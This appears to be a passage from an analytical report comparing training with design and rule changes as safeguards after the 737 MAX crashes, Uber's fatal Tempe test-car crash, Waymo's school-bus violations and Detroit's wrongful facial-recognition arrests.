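The Flight Standardization Board, an FAA group that evaluates what training pilots need for an aircraft, then had to decide what MAX pilots should learn. The FAA posted the board's first draft on April 16, 2019, and a new draft on October 6, 2020 (FAA, 2021). The first draft required only ground training. By the time the FAA cleared the MAX to return to service on November 18, 2020, each pilot also had to complete a session in a full-flight simulator.

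| Date | Source of the requirement or proposal | What pilots had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | FAA emergency directive | Follow a revised manual, with no training |
| January 2019 | Boeing's proposal | Level A: review written material |
| April 2019 | Flight Standardization Board's first draft | Level B: a computer course or classroom lesson |
| November 2020 | Final requirements | Level B, plus a one-time simulator session |

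Level B training requires no simulator, and pilots can be tested with an oral or written exam. The FAA's advisory board agreed that this level was appropriate for the redesigned MCAS. It later found the simulator session acceptable too, without explaining what had changed. A likely reason is that regulators had by then watched crews struggle in simulators under pressures that a written exam doesn't reproduce.

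EASA lists five areas that required practical training:

- adjusting the stabilizer
- a runaway stabilizer
- the functions of the flight control computer and MCAS
- unreliable airspeed readings
- several cockpit alerts at once

Before the MAX returned to service, its pilots had to complete a one-time exercise that covered all five areas. These areas also became part of the MAX training requirements, so they apply to pilots who take initial training later. The FAA's advisory board recommended that pilots of every 737 model receive extra instruction in using the trim system at their next recurrent training session. The Flight Standardization Board included trim training in its report.

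EASA's report gives no interval for repeating the practical work. This matters because pilots forget procedures sooner than they lose the ability to handle the aircraft.

Each US airline also had to get FAA approval for its revised training program before it could fly the MAX again. Approval is a useful check on what airlines plan to teach, but it doesn't establish how well pilots perform after the training.

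### Testing the procedures with crews

Before settling the requirements, regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met for nine days to evaluate the proposed training. European flight crews took part, which was better than relying on test pilots alone because the procedures have to work for the crews who will use them on routine flights.

Simulator tests led to changes in the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which pilots eventually reach when an angle-of-attack sensor is faulty. EASA found that the old version gave them far too much to do. The new version lets them silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. EASA also had its own pilots fly some failures that Boeing had already analyzed, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA identified no unsafe condition, but it found that Boeing had not considered human factors enough.

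In one case, EASA corrected Boeing's overly optimistic assumption about pilots by changing a limit on the aircraft's use, which required no retraining. Boeing had calculated the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot by assuming that they would recognize a problem in half a second. EASA found the evidence for this insufficient and based the limit on a full second.

The tests had gaps, though these don't show that the conclusions were wrong. The FAA's advisory board couldn't check how hard it was to turn the manual trim wheel, which the Ethiopian crew had been unable to do, because the forces in Boeing's engineering simulator didn't match those in the aircraft. The board had to rely on a report from Boeing, the company whose assumptions regulators were checking. EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests for one type of trim failure because the pandemic had limited its access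 to the simulator, and it planned to finish its own tests after the MAX returned to service.

It was also unclear whether the crews in the tests represented pilots elsewhere. The advisory board couldn't verify what initial and recurrent training airlines around the world require, so it declined to comment on how their pilots could be expected to respond. Its doubts extended beyond MCAS because modern aircraft are so reliable that pilots get few chances to deal with surprises. The board suggested training them in decision-making and adaptability as well as in particular skills.

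### Whether pilot training contributed to the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA emphasized what the pilots should have done. Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a trained pilot was part of the system and served as its backup. Congressional staff asked Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether discoveries such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor had struck him as serious warning signs. He said they hadn't, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene.

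This view has better support than the statements of the companies and officials. The FAA's advisory board concluded that the preliminary accident reports suggested deficiencies in how both crews understood and used the trim system. It noted that pilots had mismanaged trim in other incidents, on 737s and on other aircraft. The final Indonesian report included findings on crew training and coordination, as well as on MCAS's design and the aircraft's maintenance. The Lion Air crew that flew the aircraft the day before the crash had also landed it safely without knowing about MCAS.

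Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, made the opposing argument to Congress. He testified that the shock of a sudden crisis makes it harder for a pilot to analyze it and act, and that in both accidents a single failed sensor had quickly set off many warnings. In his view, the chain of events began years earlier, when Boeing decided to update a half-century-old design. The House committee likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had exaggerated the pilots' role and played down the design's flaws.

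Part of this disagreement comes from the word "training." An airline may have taught its pilots too little about trim, but it can correct that, and more practice might have helped. EASA also found that the crews weren't adequately trained on how MCAS behaved. The airlines could hardly have taught them this until somebody told the airlines what the software did, because Boeing had kept MCAS out of the manual.

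The advisory board thought the crews' deficiencies might have come from their airlines' training programs rather than from the individuals. Better training in trim might have saved one or both aircraft, but poor training still wasn't the main cause, because the crews needed to rescue the aircraft only after software had acted on one bad sensor. The board had concluded that the new MCAS wouldn't cause the same trouble again, but it still recommended the trim training to address a wider weakness in pilots' skills that the accidents had exposed.

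### Separating the training from the redesign

In this case, the 2018 directive came closest to testing instruction without a design change, and a second crash followed within five months. This is good evidence against relying on a written reminder while a dangerous system stays in use. It is much weaker evidence about simulator training, which no regulator had yet required for MCAS. The directive may still have helped, since nobody knows how other crews would have responded without it.

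After the second crash, regulators required changes to the software, wiring, procedures and training together. EASA described its requirements as a package that was complete only with every part included. This made sense for safety, but no one could tell from even a perfect safety record afterward how much of the improvement came from training.

The new software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once each time the aircraft detects a high angle, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the elevator, their main control over the nose. Another monitor stops any unintended nose-down trim command that the crew couldn't easily recover from by hand. Pilots should therefore rarely need to use what they practiced for an MCAS failure, which leaves researchers with almost no real uses of that training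 to measure.

The balance between design and training differed from one hazard to another:

| Hazard | Change to the aircraft | Change for the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor activates MCAS | Sensor comparison and limits on MCAS | Practice with MCAS and stabilizer problems |
| A wiring fault moves the stabilizer | Separated wiring | Revised checklist and runaway stabilizer practice |
| The sensors disagree unnoticed | A working alert on every aircraft | Revised checklist |
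| Several alerts appear at once | No immediate redesign of the alerting system | New procedures and practice with multiple alerts |

The MAX inherited its alerting system from early 737s, and EASA's evaluations found several weaknesses in it. Regulators let the aircraft return to service with new procedures and training for handling the alerts, which left pilots with more responsibility than they had for the other safety findings. Boeing agreed to a full human factors assessment within 12 months.

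The advisory board also accepted training in place of a change to the checklists. Two alerts directed pilots to short checklists, which then directed them to a third containing steps they had to perform immediately from memory. The board thought the cleanest solution was to combine all three under one title, much as the Boeing 747's handbook does. It eventually accepted separate checklists, partly because it expected the enhanced training to enable pilots to complete them. Combining the checklists would probably have been cheaper than training and would have helped every pilot who opened the handbook.

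Boeing also agreed to use flight and training data to monitor how well the alerting system, procedures and training worked. The data could show whether crews still make mistakes or have too much to do. But if every MAX pilot has taken the course, there is no untrained group to compare them with.

Regulators could have safely separated the effects of the new training and the new software by testing four groups of crews in a simulator. Two groups would fly with the old software and two with the new, and one group in each pair would get the new training. Comparing the groups within each pair would show how much the training helped with each version of the software. The tests that regulators ran were instead meant to decide whether the whole package of changes made the aircraft safe enough to fly again.

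## Safety drivers and remote staff of self-driving cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver had received both instruction and practice, unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who faced a fault that nobody had fully explained to them or trained them to handle.

Uber's safety drivers had to watch the road and take over when the automation failed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver in the crash had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes. The course covered the system's limitations and included closed-track practice with motorized dummies as pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainees had to pass written and driving tests. The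 driver had since completed the same route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber had given her an award for her performance. The board concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash.

That is a good deal more than Detroit's settlement requires.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

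| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
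| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company was training its drivers to expect them.

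Uber relied on the driver to act in an emergency. It had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake violently at false alarms, but the car didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely. By then it was too late for that, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in the UK also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or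 slowed significantly.

### Rule-breaking and complacency

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward it. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on her next lap. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

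Uber prohibited phone use in its test cars and covered the rule in the first week of training, so this was misuse by someone who presumably knew the rule. The board also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions can both be right, because choosing to stream a show at the wheel becomes more tempting after dozens of trips in a car that mostly drives itself. More training on the phone rule would not have made the job less monotonous.

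Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and it might well have caught more if it had checked recordings regularly. Its disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, in effect a lighter penalty. The board's report doesn't explain why Uber treated the two groups differently. It also gives no results for the retrained drivers, although Uber could have checked their recordings to see whether they used their phones again. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe driver before the crash.

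About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee who rode in each car and took notes on its behavior. A new tablet let the driver take the notes, so the company could test more cars. But a second person can also spot hazards, and most people would be less likely to watch television next to a colleague.

The board found that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and not doing enough to prevent their complacency. Two other factors also contributed: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

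### Uber's corrective measures

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes, most of them voluntary. The last column of the table shows which changes NTSB reported test results for.

| Measure | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed | Test of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver training | At least three weeks, with two tests | At least three weeks, with more on distraction and teamwork, annual recertification, and at least 30 extra hours for existing drivers | None |
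| People in the car | One | Two | None |
| Monitoring | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | A camera that triggers a chime and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds | None |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 | None |
| Driving software | Delayed hard braking and lost track of reclassified objects | Brakes without the delay, keeps earlier positions and allows for jaywalking | Uber's simulation |
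| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On | Volvo's simulation and closed-course tests |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph | None |

In Uber's simulation, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only the crash it most needed to prevent, so the result may not apply to other hazards. The evidence for Volvo's emergency braking is better because an outside organization tested it with a real car.

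Showing that the lower speed helps hardly required an experiment, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car traveling at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph (25² ÷ 45² ≈ 0.31).

The crash data can also be used to estimate roughly what the new camera could have done. The driver looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so if the camera sounded its chime after three seconds, she would have had 3 seconds left. By the board's calculations, she had to start braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. She would have had about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake, which is probably too little. But the camera would also have detected her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes earlier. If a supervisor had been on duty to read the report, he could have ended the trip then.

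Uber's new training is harder to judge. The old course had already covered jaywalkers and the phone rule, so more hours on distraction may have added little. Teaching two people in the car to communicate was more clearly useful, because Uber had just brought back the second person. The company also told investigators that it uses the camera as a coaching tool, so part of the training now happens on the job. This makes it even harder to separate the effects of the course and the monitoring.

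The board concluded that the second person and the camera began to address the oversight failures. None of its six recommendations was specifically about driver training, although it asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, which would normally include training.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Waymo's robotaxis have no safety driver. When the software encounters something unusual, it can send a question to a remote agent, who views video from the car's cameras and replies. In a May 2024 blog post, Waymo compared this to phoning a friend and said that the software doesn't rely solely on the agent's input and controls the car at all times. Remote agents are still operators because their answers can affect what the car does.

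An agent who answers questions avoids part of the Tempe driver's problem, which was having to watch an uneventful road for hours in case something went wrong. But the agent has to understand a street from video, without having seen what led up to the question.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a remote agent gave a wrong answer to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading students with its signals on. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but didn't hit anyone.

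The preliminary report doesn't explain the agent's answer or describe what the agent could see. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, which may have led the agent to think it was safe to go, but that is a guess. Practice with similar scenes might prevent another such mistake if the video was clear, but training couldn't have helped if the video was too poor to show the signals.

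This was automation bias in reverse, because the car had stopped correctly and then followed a person's wrong answer. Waymo could guard against this with a design change, such as requiring the car to stay stopped while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. It could also require a second agent to confirm the answer before a car passes a school bus, though two agents looking at the same bad picture could easily make the same mistake.

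### The recall and the later violations

Waymo had already made its main correction, a software change, by the time the agent gave the wrong answer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had opened an investigation in October 2025. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted that December. In certain circumstances, cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would proceed before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

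Waymo said it had updated the software by November 17, and the formal recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Suspending service during bus hours would have been the most reliable interim control, because it wouldn't have depended on the software or remote agents making the right decision. It would also have left riders without service during those hours, and Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

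The violations continued after the November update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four in Austin between the update and late January, out of at least two dozen in total. Federal investigators then looked into another from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

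In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the software fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny, which quotes the reply in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), couldn't verify this. According to the same article, NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

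This is good evidence that the fix didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The period after the update was probably much longer than the period before it, and schools and regulators may have been watching more closely. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has the same problem. It cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, but there are far more human drivers than robotaxis.

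It's also unclear how many of the later violations retraining could have prevented. The board's preliminary report describes a wrong answer from a remote agent in one incident, and NHTSA is still investigating the causes of the others. The recall changed the cars' software, so it couldn't have corrected that agent. The preliminary report doesn't mention retraining remote staff or changing their procedures. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the Austin school district in December to review data on bus lights in various conditions, which sounds more like work on the software than on the staff.

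### Qualifying remote agents

Remote agents respond to emergencies as well as reading images. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Training therefore has to cover emergencies as well as traffic signals.

Outsiders have little information for judging whether it does. The board's preliminary report on the Austin incident gives the agent's location but not their qualifications, hours of training or test results. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has raised new concerns about self-driving car companies' use of remote operators.

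It is also unclear who should set the training standard. In its Tempe report, the NTSB noted that the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles while states regulate drivers, and that this division may not suit automated test cars. It fits even less well when a remote agent in Michigan advises a car in Texas. Arizona's original 2015 order on automated vehicles allowed the person responsible for directing a car to be outside it and set no other requirement for operating the automation. Under such a rule, a company can decide how much training is enough.

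Remote agents should be easier to test than safety drivers, because a company can mix stored video of school buses with the live questions an agent receives, much as an employer plants errors to see whether staff catch them. Sending a real pedestrian in front of a test car to see whether the driver notices would be unsafe.

Such a test would need to be large. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. If, for illustration, there were 5,000 a week, one in ten led to a question, and agents answered one question in a thousand wrongly, there would be a wrong answer about every two weeks. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 test answers without a mistake, because staff with exactly that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 3,000 correctly. A hundred agents could do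 this with 30 clips each. The result would describe the staff as a whole, so a few weak agents could still go unnoticed.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

People who own cars with driver assistance also supervise automation, but they have no employer to train or monitor them. These systems can steer and keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must always watch the road. The NTSB notes that names such as Autopilot and ProPilot can add to public confusion about what the cars can do.

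A mandatory tutorial could correct that kind of misunderstanding. A carmaker could require owners to complete one, and pass a short quiz, before the feature turns on. This would improve on the written summary that Tesla drivers could ignore after the Autosteer recall. But a spouse who borrows the car or someone who buys it used might never see the tutorial unless the carmaker requires it for each driver.

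Even a driver who understands the system may stop paying attention. The board found that inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of the 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida and a 2018 crash in Culver City, California. After the Florida crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they aren't. Most responded with plans or work already under way.

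A driver-monitoring camera works on every trip, whoever is driving, and responds within seconds. But drivers can ignore an alert, as the driver in the Florida crash did, and a camera can detect where a person is looking but not what they are thinking about. Alerts also can't teach drivers what the driving system tends to miss.

The Tempe crash gives some reason to think that cameras work better than tutorials when the problem is inattention. Three weeks of training, two tests and a clear rule didn't keep that driver's eyes on the road, so a half-hour tutorial seems unlikely to do so for someone driving home from work. But she was one of 254 drivers at Uber's Tempe center, and a driver who crashed may not be typical of those who took the course. The board's findings don't show how the others would have behaved without the training.

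A carmaker with cameras already in its vehicles could settle much of this by requiring the tutorial for a randomly chosen half of new owners and comparing how long drivers in each half look away from the road over the following months. A quiz would show whether the tutorial changed drivers' beliefs about the system, but not whether they watched the road more closely.

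## Detroit police and facial recognition

A detective who receives a facial recognition match has days or months to check it, while the safety driver in Tempe had seconds to notice that her car was going wrong. Yet in three known cases, Detroit police relied on a false match and arrested the wrong person. Each time, detectives had shown a witness a photo lineup. The witness's choice seemed to confirm the match, but it was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

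### From a list of candidates to a suspect

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of the faces in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists candidates, usually with the highest scores first. The right person can be anywhere on the list or missing from it, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police wrongly arrested Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023.

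The search in Woodruff's case returned 73 candidates. At most one of them could be the woman on the video, so at least 72 were innocent. The search covered only arrest photos, so if Michigan police had never arrested that woman, all 73 were wrong. The image used for the search was also poor, because the woman was looking to one side and her hat hid her forehead and eyebrows.

An examiner looks through the candidates and may pick one as an "investigative lead." The brief cites research by David White and colleagues, who found that people make errors about half the time when deciding which faces on a candidate list match the search image. The detective then receives the lead without having seen the dozens of other candidates, some of whom may look just as much like the suspect. Seeing only one name makes automation bias more likely.

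Detroit detectives then put the lead's photo in a lineup with five "fillers," photos of other people that an officer had picked by hand. The software had found the lead by searching a huge database for faces that resembled the culprit's, so the lead probably looked more like the culprit than any filler did. A witness who picked the closest face would then pick the lead, even if the lead was innocent.

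Suppose the suspect is guilty in 50 of 100 hypothetical lineups, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, they pick 30 guilty suspects and 5 innocent ones, so about 86 percent of the suspects they pick are guilty. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes whom witnesses pick 40 percent of the time, they pick 20 innocent suspects, and the figure falls to 60 percent. The witness may be equally sincere and confident in both situations, so a detective can't tell which one applies by watching the lineup.

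### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The suspect on the security video was a Black man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap, PBS reports. Detroit police sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. Police wrote in a brief report that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit," which sounds like an identification, although the search had produced only a candidate.

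Officers then built a lineup around Williams's photo and showed it to a security contractor who hadn't been in the store that day and knew the thief only from the same poor footage. The contractor picked Williams. This added almost no evidence, because the contractor was comparing a photo with a video, much as the software had done. According to the ACLU, the detective then omitted from his warrant application facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable both steps were. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters.

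A course could have taught the detective why the lineup was nearly worthless. It would have helped less with the warrant application if he knew what he was leaving out, and the settlement didn't determine whether he did.

Detroit bought its facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The first policy took effect in September 2019, after the search but four months before the arrest. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and defined a match as only a lead.

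The city's lawyer, Lawrence Garcia, told Cities Today that the arrest came from a "shoddy investigation," not faulty technology. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement that general policies on technology guided officers at the time, and that the department has since changed its facial recognition policies. The city's explanation is partly right, because a competent investigation would have cleared Williams even after a bad match. But if the detective was careless because he didn't understand the match he had been given, the explanation also supports training.

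### What officers must learn and what they may no longer do

The June 2024 settlement combines a training program with new rules. All officers review the rules yearly, and the courses for new detectives, sergeants and lieutenants also cover them. A longer course for investigators and their supervisors covers how a search works, which photos are in each database, how examiners compare faces, and how to read the report that comes with a lead. Only trained facial recognition examiners may teach it. The course is well suited to the problem in the Woodruff case, where the detective received only one name from a long list of guesses.

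The rules cover the same weaknesses but restrict what officers do. The table compares the two at each step of the Williams case, using the text filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

| Step in the Williams case | What officers must learn | What they may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| A search over a store theft | Which crimes justify a search | Search for anything but a violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
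| A blurry still | How image quality affects accuracy | Run a search on an unsuitable image |
| A lineup built on the match | Why a lead is not an identification | Hold a lineup without other reliable evidence, or include the photo that the search found |
| A witness who had seen only the video | The rules on lineups | Show a lineup to anyone who did not see the suspect in person |
| A warrant based on the match and the lineup | What evidence a warrant needs | Make an arrest or request a warrant without further independent evidence |

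Several of these rules would each have prevented Williams's arrest, even if the detective had learned nothing from the course. Most also require someone other than the detective to act. The unit that runs searches must reject a request that breaks the rules, and a second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead. Before a lineup, another supervisor must check that there is a separate reason to suspect the person. Two commanding officers must then approve an arrest or warrant request in writing. Several colleagues now have a chance to catch a detective's mistake, although they could sign the forms without reading them.

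The course still matters where a rule calls for judgment. The policy doesn't allow an arrest based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup identification, but it lists eyewitness testimony among the kinds of evidence that can support one. An officer who doesn't understand why the lineup is weak evidence could easily count the same witness twice, once for the lineup and once for the testimony.

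Some of the rules are older than the settlement. The limit on which crimes police can use face searches for dates from 2019. After Woodruff sued in 2023, the police chief, James White, announced that police could no longer put photos from face searches into lineups. Fortune (2024) reports that he also required evidence other than the face search that a suspect had the means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime. Under the settlement, the city can't weaken such protections during the four years in which the court can enforce the agreement.

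### Since the settlement

Detroit's police have nearly stopped using facial recognition. They told BridgeDetroit that they used it 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. In 2020, 60 percent of 115 requests produced a possible match.

The department attributes the decline to its August 2024 policy changes. That is plausible, because a match is less useful to a detective who must find other evidence before holding a lineup. The course and the publicity around three lawsuits may also have discouraged searches, and the yearly totals can't separate these effects. The lower share of leads might mean that examiners have become stricter or that detectives now save the technology for difficult cases, but nine searches are too few to tell.

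The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated policy from January 1 to December 28, 2025. This is the department's own count, and it covers only searches, whereas the wrongful arrests resulted from what detectives did after a search. A detective could request a search properly and still hold an improper lineup. The report gives no figures on how many officers have completed the training or what they learned.

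The settlement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to audit, within 180 days, every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. For each one, auditors had to record whether police had held a lineup and whether independent evidence supported the arrest. If they found no such evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audit could therefore show how often detectives had made the same mistake as in the Williams case without anyone suing.

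A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary. Without the audit's findings, nobody outside the department can say whether the three known cases were rare lapses or routine practice. Training everyone would be justified if the habit was widespread, but a few careless detectives might instead need individual correction.

The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many arrests or convictions facial recognition has led to. It seems to have counted some arrests before. An earlier BridgeDetroit article reported that White said in 2023 that the technology had helped police identify and arrest 16 murder suspects that year. The settlement's policy requires an annual report that includes the number of cases in which the technology assisted an investigation, so the department should be collecting similar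 data.

Even the number of searches is hard to verify. Detroit police can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them, as they did in the Williams case, and say their reports include those searches. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the agency wanted $1,000 to produce the records. The outlet narrowed its request and was still waiting when it published.

Another woman, LaDonna Crutchfield, has sued. She says police wrongly arrested her in January 2024 because of facial recognition, but the city says the technology was not involved, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*. The arrest came five months before the settlement, so it isn't evidence against the new training.

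An absence of later wrongful arrests would be weak evidence that the training worked. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, the three known wrongful arrests amount to about one per 230 searches. At nine searches a year, that rate would produce one roughly every 25 years, even if officers were no better at reading a match than before. The estimate is crude because it assumes a steady number of searches and counts only the wrongful arrests that became public. Still, the department won't learn whether its training works by waiting for arrests. It could learn more by planting false leads in mock case files.

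### Warnings that came with the match

Telling detectives that a facial recognition match is only a lead is the simplest kind of training, and police forces have done it for years. The ACLU of Maryland argued in a letter to the Maryland State Police that these warnings don't prevent wrongful arrests. It counted at least seven wrongful arrests across the country at the time, and wrote that police had received such a warning in most of the known cases.

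The letter gives details for four of them. The officer responsible for arresting both Williams and Michael Oliver, another Detroit man, had received a warning that a result was not a positive identification and needed further investigation. An officer in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after receiving a warning that included the words "not probable cause to make an arrest" in capitals. In Woodruff's case, the warning was in Detroit's policy, which had been in force for more than three years.

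The ACLU is a party to this dispute. Its lawyers represented Williams, it filed briefs supporting Oliver, Parks and Woodruff, and it opposes all police use of facial recognition. But the letter quotes the warnings from court exhibits and police policy, so readers don't have to rely on the ACLU's own account of them.

White called Woodruff's arrest "absolutely inexcusable" and blamed human error rather than the facial recognition system. The Michigan State Police argue on their website that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Neither argument contradicts the ACLU's evidence on warnings, which matters a great deal if human error caused the arrests, because the people who erred had already been told not to trust a match by itself.

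The ACLU's count shows that a warning isn't enough to prevent every wrongful arrest, but it doesn't measure how many a warning prevents, because it includes only failures. If every match comes with a warning, every wrongful arrest will follow one, whether warnings stop nine mistakes in ten or none. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often detectives dropped a bad lead after reading the warning.

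The old wording may also have been part of the problem. Detectives were told to determine any connection through "further investigation," and a detective who held a lineup could reasonably think he had done so. The new warning changes this to "further *independent* investigation" and adds that a result is always false when the suspect's photo isn't in the database. The report must also list how many other photos of the same person the database holds and when each was taken. These details could give a detective reason to doubt a match, for instance if the search returned an old photo of someone who has newer ones on file. Officers still have to learn from the policy or the course that a lineup isn't independent, because the warning doesn't include this.

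### Wrongful arrests elsewhere

Newer cases follow a similar pattern. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who he says arrested him for check fraud in 2024 based solely on a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio's complaint says that the Florence Police Department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If Osorio's account is correct, the case is a reason for training only if the detective didn't know the policy, rather than knowing it and not following it.

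Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, over a series of bank frauds. She spent nearly six months in jail starting in July 2025, although for part of that time she was also held over probation violations in an unrelated matter. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her lawsuit likewise cites policies against relying only on a facial recognition match, including the policy in neighboring West Fargo, whose police ran the search.

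Fargo's police chief at the time also said that West Fargo had searched using the photo on a fake ID, but Fargo's detectives assumed the system had also checked the bank's surveillance pictures. A general warning about accuracy wouldn't have corrected this misunderstanding, but a report showing which image the software had searched probably would have. Detroit's settlement now requires such a report.

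Fargo responded by refusing further information from West Fargo's system and adding oversight of facial recognition leads. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* mentions no order to retrain anyone. Osorio's case hasn't reached a remedy. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen arrests blamed on facial recognition in recent years. Detroit remains unusual. When the ACLU filed its brief for Woodruff in December 2024, it knew of no other department that had matched Detroit's protections.

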